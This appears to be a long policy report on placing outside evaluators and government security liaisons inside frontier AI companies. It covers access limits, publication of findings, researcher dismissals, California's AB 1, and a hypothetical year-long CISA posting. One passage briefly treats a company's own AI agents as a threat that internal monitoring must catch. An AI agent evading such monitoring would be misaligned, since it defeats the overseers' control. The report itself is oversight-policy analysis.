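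A fixed stay is easy to plan but can end before the evaluators have finished, as it would have at OpenAI without the extra visits. A flexible stay lasts until the evaluators have completed the agreed tests, though the two sides may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because AI companies change their models, tools and permissions so often that a good result can soon be out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check months later that a repair still works. They may grow too close to their hosts, as resident bank examiners can, so the paper suggests that colleagues based outside the company review their findings.

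Companies that are not ready for permanent evaluators have to decide when visits should happen. A regular schedule gives the company time to tidy its records. Visits after a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities put scarce experts where they are most useful, but the evaluators may depend on the company to tell them about these events. Surprise visits give the most accurate picture but are awkward to arrange because each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. The paper treats all three approaches as stopgaps.

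The contract should also protect the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, keep control of their text and refuse payment that depends on what they find. Rotating evaluators would also help, but few people are qualified, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems.

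### Keeping the company's secrets

An evaluator working in a company's office will learn things unrelated to the assessment, perhaps from a whiteboard or an overheard conversation. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting what evaluators can access and what they can take out of the building. Evaluators would have access only to the systems they need, and the company would log their activity and be able to cut off access quickly. They would work on company laptops and sit away from unrelated teams. A lawyer could review their notes before they left the building. Patent lawsuits offer a precedent, since experts may read a rival's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office but may not take copies.

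None of this affects what evaluators remember. To reduce that risk, the paper suggests background checks, confidentiality agreements and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. It points out that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less of this risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a rival. This is a good answer to a company that worries about individual evaluators.

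On-site review does less to address worries about the evaluator's organisation. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to tell that one company's monitoring lags behind the other's. That improves its advice but also makes it an attractive target for spies. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The incidents strengthen the case for on-site review, which bank regulators are also adopting for their most sensitive data.

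Too many controls can defeat the purpose of the visit. If a company decides which rooms evaluators enter, who accompanies them and which notes they keep, it can steer them away from unexpected discoveries without refusing a request. None of the arrangements requires a government security clearance. This is convenient for evaluators from abroad, but it also means the role does not entitle any evaluator to read classified warnings about the host company.

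### Who hears about a problem

The paper's options for publication range from publishing nothing, to stating only that an assessment took place, to a summary, to a detailed report with evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. The company could correct errors and redact sensitive facts, but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

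They also discuss an exit clause, under which a company could block the findings but would still have to reveal that the assessment had happened. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. It would also let the company suppress the reports that the public most needs, although a missing report would make people suspicious.

A company's lawyers may worry about any written findings, even unpublished ones. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The paper suggests that evaluators agree to tell the company about any such demand where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

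The paper proposes that a named senior employee be responsible for the company's response to serious problems. If that fails, evaluators would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The government would hear only about especially serious or unresolved concerns that these bodies had failed to address. By contrast, analysts at Britain's Huawei centre sent their findings to the government and the company at the same time. The paper's slower route gives a company a chance to fix problems privately, but it is better suited to a bad internal policy than to an intrusion in progress.

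### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, less than a week before Anthropic announced METR's standing team, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

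The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something without permission, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have annoyed it. The messages that would settle the question are not public.

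Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved METR will probably think hard before answering METR's next question, or ask a lawyer first. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell evaluators who work in the office things they have not told management, which is a large part of the case for embedding. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators cannot see them.

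A company can reduce this fear by writing down in advance what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic took a partial step towards this by encouraging its employees to treat METR's staff like colleagues. The protocols that OpenAI announced five weeks after the dismissals include a section on employee discussions. Such a promise would still be weaker than legal protection, because the company would decide whether an employee had stayed within the limits.

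### What California's bill would make compulsory

Voluntary assessments cover only the companies that agree to them. On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would make assessments mandatory for the largest developers. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state.

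If the state assigned evaluators, it would be harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as Charnock and colleagues describe, so the auditor has an incentive to please the developer.

Other parts of AB 1 would give the evaluators' work more force:

- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before releasing them.
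- They would report critical safety incidents to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.
- Whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

The bill builds on SB 53, a 2025 state law that mainly required companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face met that law's reporting threshold, and that the public knows about many recent incidents only because companies chose to disclose them.

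In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that California's attorney general is sponsoring AB 1 and that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. Mowshowitz also expects critics to say that such rules favour the big AI companies, and replies that those companies are the ones the rules would restrict. Staffing may be a more serious difficulty. Few organisations can do this work, and METR and Apollo already have people committed to the pilots. If the state had to place teams in several companies at once, it might have to accept less experienced evaluators or people who had recently worked for the companies they were assessing.

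### If the evaluator were a government official

Without a law like AB 1, a government official in METR's position would also need the company's permission to be there, and the company could narrow the work or end it. Under such a law, the company would have to admit the evaluator and could negotiate only how the visit would work.

METR writes for the public, though Anthropic can see a draft and cut certain facts. A seconded intelligence official would write mainly for the home agency, possibly in a classified document that the company would never see or redact. The company might prefer this to bad publicity, but the public would lose the kind of open disagreement that METR published in November.

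Staff would also have more reason to be careful, because telling an official about an embarrassing failure might set off an investigation. The official would probably hear fewer of the offhand remarks that reveal a problem early.

In return, the company might gain a cleared official's knowledge of foreign spies. METR's employee at Anthropic could find gaps in monitoring without that knowledge, because the threat was the company's own AI agents and all the evidence was inside the company. If a foreign service had recruited an engineer, some of the evidence would probably be outside the company.

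## Proposals to place government security liaisons inside AI companies

Since 2024, researchers, think tanks and AI companies have published many proposals for the US government to help protect frontier models from theft. Most call for better briefings, faster security clearances or visiting teams of government hackers. Very few would station an official permanently inside a company. Among the proposals described here, only a 2024 paper would do so, and it proposes inspectors rather than liaisons.

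### RAND's four options

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to improve security at AI developers. The RAND researchers studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Spares industry |
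|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Security authorisation for companies that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

Under the strictest option, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect companies in person and run its own penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, with further penalties for each day a company left the problem unfixed. A resident inspector would fit this option, while a security liaison fits the last option, which depends on companies choosing to cooperate.

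The low score for voluntary collaboration seems fair for the industry as a whole, because the companies with the weakest security may be the ones that do not take part. It is less useful for judging how much a company that wants help could gain. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not rate a liaison separately.

### One agency to call

AI companies hear from several federal agencies. Mitch and colleagues report complaints that the government's information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agency contacts causes confusion. An industry expert also told them that the government shares too much short-lived technical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. The evidence from AI companies is thin, since the footnotes cite a single interview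 in March 2025 for these complaints. But the complaints are consistent with a 2019 survey of organisations that used threat intelligence, in which only 15 to 18% of respondents named a government programme as their main source.

The researchers recommend a single lead agency and describe how it might handle a warning about a phishing campaign against AI companies. In their example, an intelligence agency writes a tearline, a version of its report that can be shared more widely, and the lead agency passes it to the companies' security teams. The teams search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency then removes the companies' names and sends the combined results to the intelligence agencies, which give more detail to any company that found traces of the campaign. A government liaison inside a company could speed this up by helping it search in the right place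 the first time.

Other proposals would also create a central contact but differ on which agency it should be. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* asks the president to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for supporting it. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, would make ODNI the hub for information about AI risks, working with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than that centre. If every proposed agency set up its own contact point, the confusion would get worse.

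### Company staff who can receive intelligence

Several proposals would clear more company staff to read classified warnings. Mitch and colleagues suggest either clearing vetted staff or writing tearlines (less sensitive versions of classified reports) for the companies. Google already handles classified data, but newer AI companies may lack the secure rooms needed to do so. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that the government help AI companies get their premises cleared and train the security officers who would run them.

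Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes further and would require federal vetting and clearance for people who work on the riskiest models. This would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies depend on. Clearing a few members of the security team would exclude far fewer people and would probably be almost as useful for receiving warnings.

### Government teams that test a company's defences

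Mitch and colleagues recommend offering AI companies the government's own red teams, some of which use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers. Government teams can also work for longer than commercial ones. A CISA team spent eight months on one federal agency, including nearly 200 days testing its defences, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

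Companies may not want government testers. They might fear for their trade secrets and their customers' privacy, or expect any weakness the testers found to bring more government scrutiny. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a "purple team", in which government testers work openly alongside the company's defenders. This is the closest their recommendations come to a liaison, though the testers would leave when the exercise ended.

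Rosen and Covino want the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its existing industry partnership to frontier AI developers and their data centres, for voluntary threat detection and analysis. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes much more aggressive quarterly tests, led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and company insiders' login details. Companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. The agencies would then be supervising companies rather than just helping them, and companies would presumably be less willing to invite tests if they had to act on the results.

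A company's need for government security experts depends on which attackers it is trying to keep out. RAND rates the security of model weights on a five-level scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reported that no company had reached level 3, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with their own money. Level 5, meant to stop the best-funded foreign states, would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. A company still working towards level 3 may therefore benefit more from an ordinary security consultant than from an NSA analyst.

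Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies.

### Help with vetting employees

An AI company can check a job applicant's criminal record but cannot search intelligence databases. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Government vetting could help with both threats.

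The government could vet staff in sensitive jobs through the full clearance process, which is open only to citizens. Mitch and colleagues also describe a narrower background check that does not grant a clearance. It could cover foreigners but would need new legal authority. More cheaply, companies could submit names and receive a pass or fail for each. American chemical plants once screened staff against the terrorist watchlist in a similar way, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

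A pass-or-fail answer from a government database check protects the government's sources, but the employer cannot judge how serious the concern is and the employee has no specific claim to contest. The databases can also be wrong or out of date. A liaison based at the company could not correct them, but might be able to tell the company that a match was weak before it dismissed someone.

### The one proposal for a permanent place

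*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends "embedded auditors or resident inspectors" at companies whose AI systems have major implications for national security. The auditors would have privileged access to security-relevant information, regularly attend meetings with company staff and interview them about safety and security. The idea comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

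The purpose is detection. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company's researchers are the first to see dangerous abilities in a new model, and the government hears too late or not at all. An auditor who attended the researchers' meetings could hear about the abilities the same week. In another scenario, a foreign state steals a model's weights, probably with an insider's help, while officials and companies are still discussing whether national security staff should work inside the companies to protect the weights. Such staff would be much closer to security liaisons than to auditors, but the paper does not separate the two jobs.

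The recommendation is only a few sentences long. It does not specify which agency would send the auditors, what they could report, or whether a company could refuse them. The paper also recommends a lighter alternative of regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers. A government unsure about embedding auditors could try the interviews first, although staff might be less open with a monthly visitor.

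### Proposals from companies, Congress and Britain

AI companies have asked the government to share intelligence, but not to place officials inside them. Mitch and colleagues report that Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House called for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies" and faster clearances for industry staff. They attribute the idea of making the Commerce Department's centre the liaison to OpenAI's proposals from the same month.

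When the companies offered outsiders a place inside, they offered it to independent evaluators. Within days, experts backed by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton sent a letter of conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would also rely on outsiders, requiring large developers to hire licensed private auditors who would report to the Commerce Department's centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft, also proposes audits, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). OpenAI supports compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

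*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors over government ones because AI changes fast and auditing it takes deep technical knowledge, which governments struggle to maintain. It also argues that private auditors prevent one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. These are good arguments about auditing, but they apply less well to catching foreign spies, because private auditors have no foreign intelligence to draw on.

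British bodies have published less on government liaisons, and none appears to have proposed placing one in an AI company's security team. The nearest British work seems to be *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the defence think tank RUSI, which Charnock and colleagues cite. It covers third-party access in general.

### An illustrative design: two officials for one year

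In a hypothetical arrangement that no agency or company has proposed, two American officials would join a frontier AI company's security team for a year to help protect its model weights from foreign spies.

CISA sends both liaisons. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers, but a company might not want to show its weak points to an agency with the NSA's other roles. The 2026 order on early access lets the NSA's director both set the standards and decide which models they cover, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The Commerce Department's centre seems more neutral, but in November its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The FBI's job is to stop spies on American soil, as Arnold points out, but it also investigates companies. CISA has little regulatory power over AI companies and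 does not hack foreign governments.

One of the two officials is a CISA network defender. The other is an analyst from the NSA's cybersecurity staff, on loan to CISA for the year, who has no hacking duties and is there to supply the knowledge of foreign spies that CISA lacks. CISA is allowed to give companies technical assistance on request, so it could probably arrange the posting without using the exchange statutes.

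The officials have three tasks:

- They review who and what can copy the model weights.
- They help the company ask for intelligence and act on it.
- They join purple-team exercises.

The liaisons do not test models, help with sales to the government or search customer accounts. Company engineers run every search of company systems, and a log records who asked for it and why.

Both officials report to one manager at CISA, and the company's head of security gets a copy of every written report. The agreement lists every office that may give the officials instructions or receive their findings. Without such a list, the NSA or the White House could ask them for informal updates without the company knowing.

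Four company employees need Top Secret clearances: the head of security, a deputy, the engineer who leads the response to intrusions, and a lawyer. The deputy can act on warnings when the head of security is away. The company applies for the clearances at least six months before the officials arrive. At first, the four can read classified material at a nearby government office, which is slow but cheaper than building a secure room for a one-year trial. Everyone else works from tearlines, which are summaries of classified reports with the sensitive details removed.

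The officials use company laptops, and the agreement limits what they can send out.

| Information | Who outside the company may receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of an attack, such as a malicious web address | CISA, which may warn other companies without naming this one | The same day |
| A serious weakness in the company's defences | CISA, which learns only that it exists and remains open | After 30 days, if the company has not fixed it |
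| Customer data, research plans and unreleased models' abilities | Nobody | Never, unless the last row applies |
| Evidence of spying, danger to life or serious federal crime | The FBI or the Justice Department | As soon as the officials recognise it |

The posting ends after twelve months, with a one-month handover if the company wants successors. Either side can end it early, but CISA then publishes that it ended. This makes it harder for a company to quietly send home an official who has found something embarrassing. For a year afterwards, neither official may work for the company or a competitor, or help the government judge the company's bids or models. Federal law would not impose all of these limits, so the officials must accept them in writing, and the company promises not to hire them.

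### First test: a hole in the protection of the weights

In the third month, the CISA official notices that an automated backup account can read the full weights of an unreleased model, and that no alarm covers the account. The official tells the head of security that afternoon. An engineer restricts the account and checks the logs for misuse.

The logs show two logins from an unfamiliar address. The NSA analyst asks the agency about the address and gets back a tearline linking it to a foreign hacking group. The company now has a reason to treat the logins as an intrusion, which it might not have had from the logs alone, and this kind of help is the strongest argument for having the officials there.

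If closing the hole took longer because it meant rebuilding the backup system and delaying a new model by a month, the company might put it off. After 30 days CISA would learn that a serious weakness remained open, but it could not order a repair, just as the staff of Britain's Huawei centre could not order Huawei to make one. CISA's head might be able to persuade the company's chief executive by phone.

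CISA might also want to warn other AI companies about the same mistake. There are so few frontier companies that the others could easily guess which one made it. That company should see the warning's wording before it goes out, but should not be able to block it.

### Second test: a breach of the law

In the sixth month, an employee tells the NSA analyst over lunch that the company knowingly gave a foreign customer access to advanced chips without the required export licence. This is unrelated to the analyst's tasks, but it may be a federal crime.

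The analyst, who remains an NSA employee while on loan to CISA, cannot promise to keep it secret. Executive Order 12333 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to report possible violations of certain federal criminal laws to the Attorney General, even if the suspect does not work for the government. The rule does not apply to the CISA official in the same way, but anyone who conceals a federal felony they know about commits a crime, so CISA could not safely promise secrecy either.

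Under the agreement, the analyst starts the report and tells the company's lawyer. The company can then make its own disclosure, and the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor. The analyst does not tell the lawyer if the analyst has reason to think a warning would lead someone to destroy evidence.

If the officials learned of a minor civil breach, such as a late notice under a state law, they would tell only the company's lawyer. This would keep the posting focused on countering spies, but people might reasonably be angry to learn later that two federal officials had known about the breach and told no one else.

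The officials therefore cannot promise the company full confidentiality, but they can tell employees in advance which breaches they will report.

### Third test: a flaw that the NSA could use

In the ninth month, the NSA analyst and a company engineer find a previously unknown flaw in software that runs many of the world's data centres. The company wants to fix it, but the NSA could use it to spy on foreign networks.

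The agreement treats any flaw found on the company's systems as the company's information. The engineer writes the record, and the company tells the software's maker the same day without asking the government. This matters legally because the executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If the analyst wrote the record in a government report, the NSA could more easily claim it.

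The White House's rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw also exempt flaws found through security research or incident response if an agency plans to disclose them quickly. CISA could therefore support the company's decision without sending the flaw to a committee that includes the NSA.

The agreement forbids the analyst from telling the NSA about the flaw before the software's maker has released a patch, but nobody outside the NSA could easily check whether the analyst complied. Even if the analyst waits, many organisations install patches late, and the NSA could use the flaw against them in the meantime. Sending two CISA officials instead would reduce this risk, but the company would lose the person who recognised the foreign hackers in the third month.

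The design also does not help with flaws the NSA already knows about. If the analyst arrives knowing that a program the company uses has a secret flaw, the agreement cannot make the analyst reveal it. The company could ask for someone who has never worked on such flaws, but it would have to trust the NSA about that person's work history.

### Foreign staff and customers

AI companies employ many foreign researchers and sell to foreign governments and businesses. A Chinese-born engineer might worry that government liaisons were there to watch people like them. A European ministry might decide that its data was no longer safe with a company that had an NSA analyst on its security team.

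The company could publish most of the agreement, including the ban on searching customer data. It could also promise that the officials will not investigate employees because of their nationality, and give staff someone independent to complain to. CISA's name on the agreement would help a little.

These measures would reassure only some people. A foreign customer cannot check the search logs, and has good reason to think that an American company would obey a secret American order anyway. The extra loss of trust may be small for a company already known to work with the NSA, but it could outweigh the benefit of the officials' help for a company that markets itself as independent of governments.

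### Help that turns into enforcement

Companies will not show an official their mistakes if they expect to be fined for them. A fine could follow even if the official acts in good faith, because a report meant to help may reach a regulator through other offices.

Aviation partly addresses this problem by having an agency other than the regulator collect reports. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. The FAA may not use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Choosing a liaison from an agency with little regulatory power applies the same principle.

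The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered similar protection by barring agencies from using threat information that companies shared under it to regulate those companies' lawful activities. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to update the law, which was due to expire in September 2025, and make clear that it covered AI companies. But the law applied to technical information about threats and defences, and an official working inside a company would also overhear conversations. Only a new law could reliably stop a regulator from using those. Until Congress passes one, a company has to rely on the agreement and on CISA wanting other companies to invite its staff.

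### When a company search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A company that suspects an engineer of copying model weights can usually read the engineer's work messages without a warrant. If a government official reads them, or asks a company employee to do it, a court may treat it as a government search.

Courts generally ask whether the government knew about or encouraged the search, and whether the person searching mainly wanted to help the authorities or had other reasons. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a child protection centre had opened an email that an internet company forwarded to it. A federal appeals court held that the centre, though formally private, had acted as part of the government or as its agent. A later ruling allowed the evidence anyway because the people involved had acted in good faith.

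If two government officials embedded in an AI company help to catch a spy, the spy's lawyer could argue that the court should exclude the best evidence because the officials had no warrant. The company would have been better able to use the same evidence if its own staff had found it alone.

The problem is manageable for the company's own systems. A company can consent to a search of its servers, and in 2007 another appeals court held that an employer could consent to a search of an employee's workplace computer. The company should tell staff in writing that officials may see work accounts. Its engineers should conduct searches only for the company's own security purposes, under rules that were in force before the officials arrived. Once the engineers suspect a particular person of a crime, they should stop taking suggestions from the officials and let the FBI seek a warrant.

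Customers' conversations with a model are harder to share with the officials, because the customers have not agreed to let the government read them and other privacy laws may apply. These are good legal reasons to keep the officials away from customer data, and the experience with phone company staff at the FBI is another reason.

### Too few specialists, and too little pay

Mitch and colleagues note that government red teams already struggle to hire and keep staff, and that CISA's red team shrank in early 2025. LawAI concluded that employing hundreds of AI security specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. It added that the people with the most current expertise usually work at the AI companies.

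Placing two officials at each of five companies would take ten people, far fewer than LawAI had in mind. The officials also do not need to be AI experts, because the companies' engineers understand the models. The companies need someone who knows how foreign spies work and can get an answer from an intelligence agency. Someone with that background could probably learn enough about model weights in a month or two.

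Ten people is still a lot if they are among the agencies' best. After a year at an AI company, they would understand both AI and espionage, and every frontier company would want to hire them. A year's wait would delay their departure but probably not prevent it. Rosen and Covino, like LawAI, propose a reserve of cleared experts, which would help with emergencies but not with work that requires being in the office every day.

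### China's police posts and the allegation about Twitter

In August 2015 China's Ministry of Public Security announced that it would set up police offices inside major internet companies, which it said would help the police catch illegal online activity early. In China that can include criticising the government, so the offices brought censors and investigators closer to the people who ran the websites.

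In 2022, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire one or more of its agents, who would have had access to large amounts of sensitive data. Twitter said his complaint was full of inaccuracies, and the allegation remains unproven. If it is true, the danger was that users did not know about the agents and the company could not easily remove them.

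The illustrative design differs from both. The company invites the officials and can send them home, the public can read most of the terms, and the officials may not access customer data. But these differences depend on the company being free to refuse. An AI company that needs government contracts and early approval of its models might not feel able to turn down an offer of two officials or ask them to leave.

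A government could also change the terms of a posting after it began. Officials sent to look for foreign spies could be ordered to look for leakers, and then for users who had broken no law. Limiting each posting to one year would help, because the company and the government would both have to agree to renew it. It would also help to require CISA to publish any change to the officials' tasks before it takes effect.
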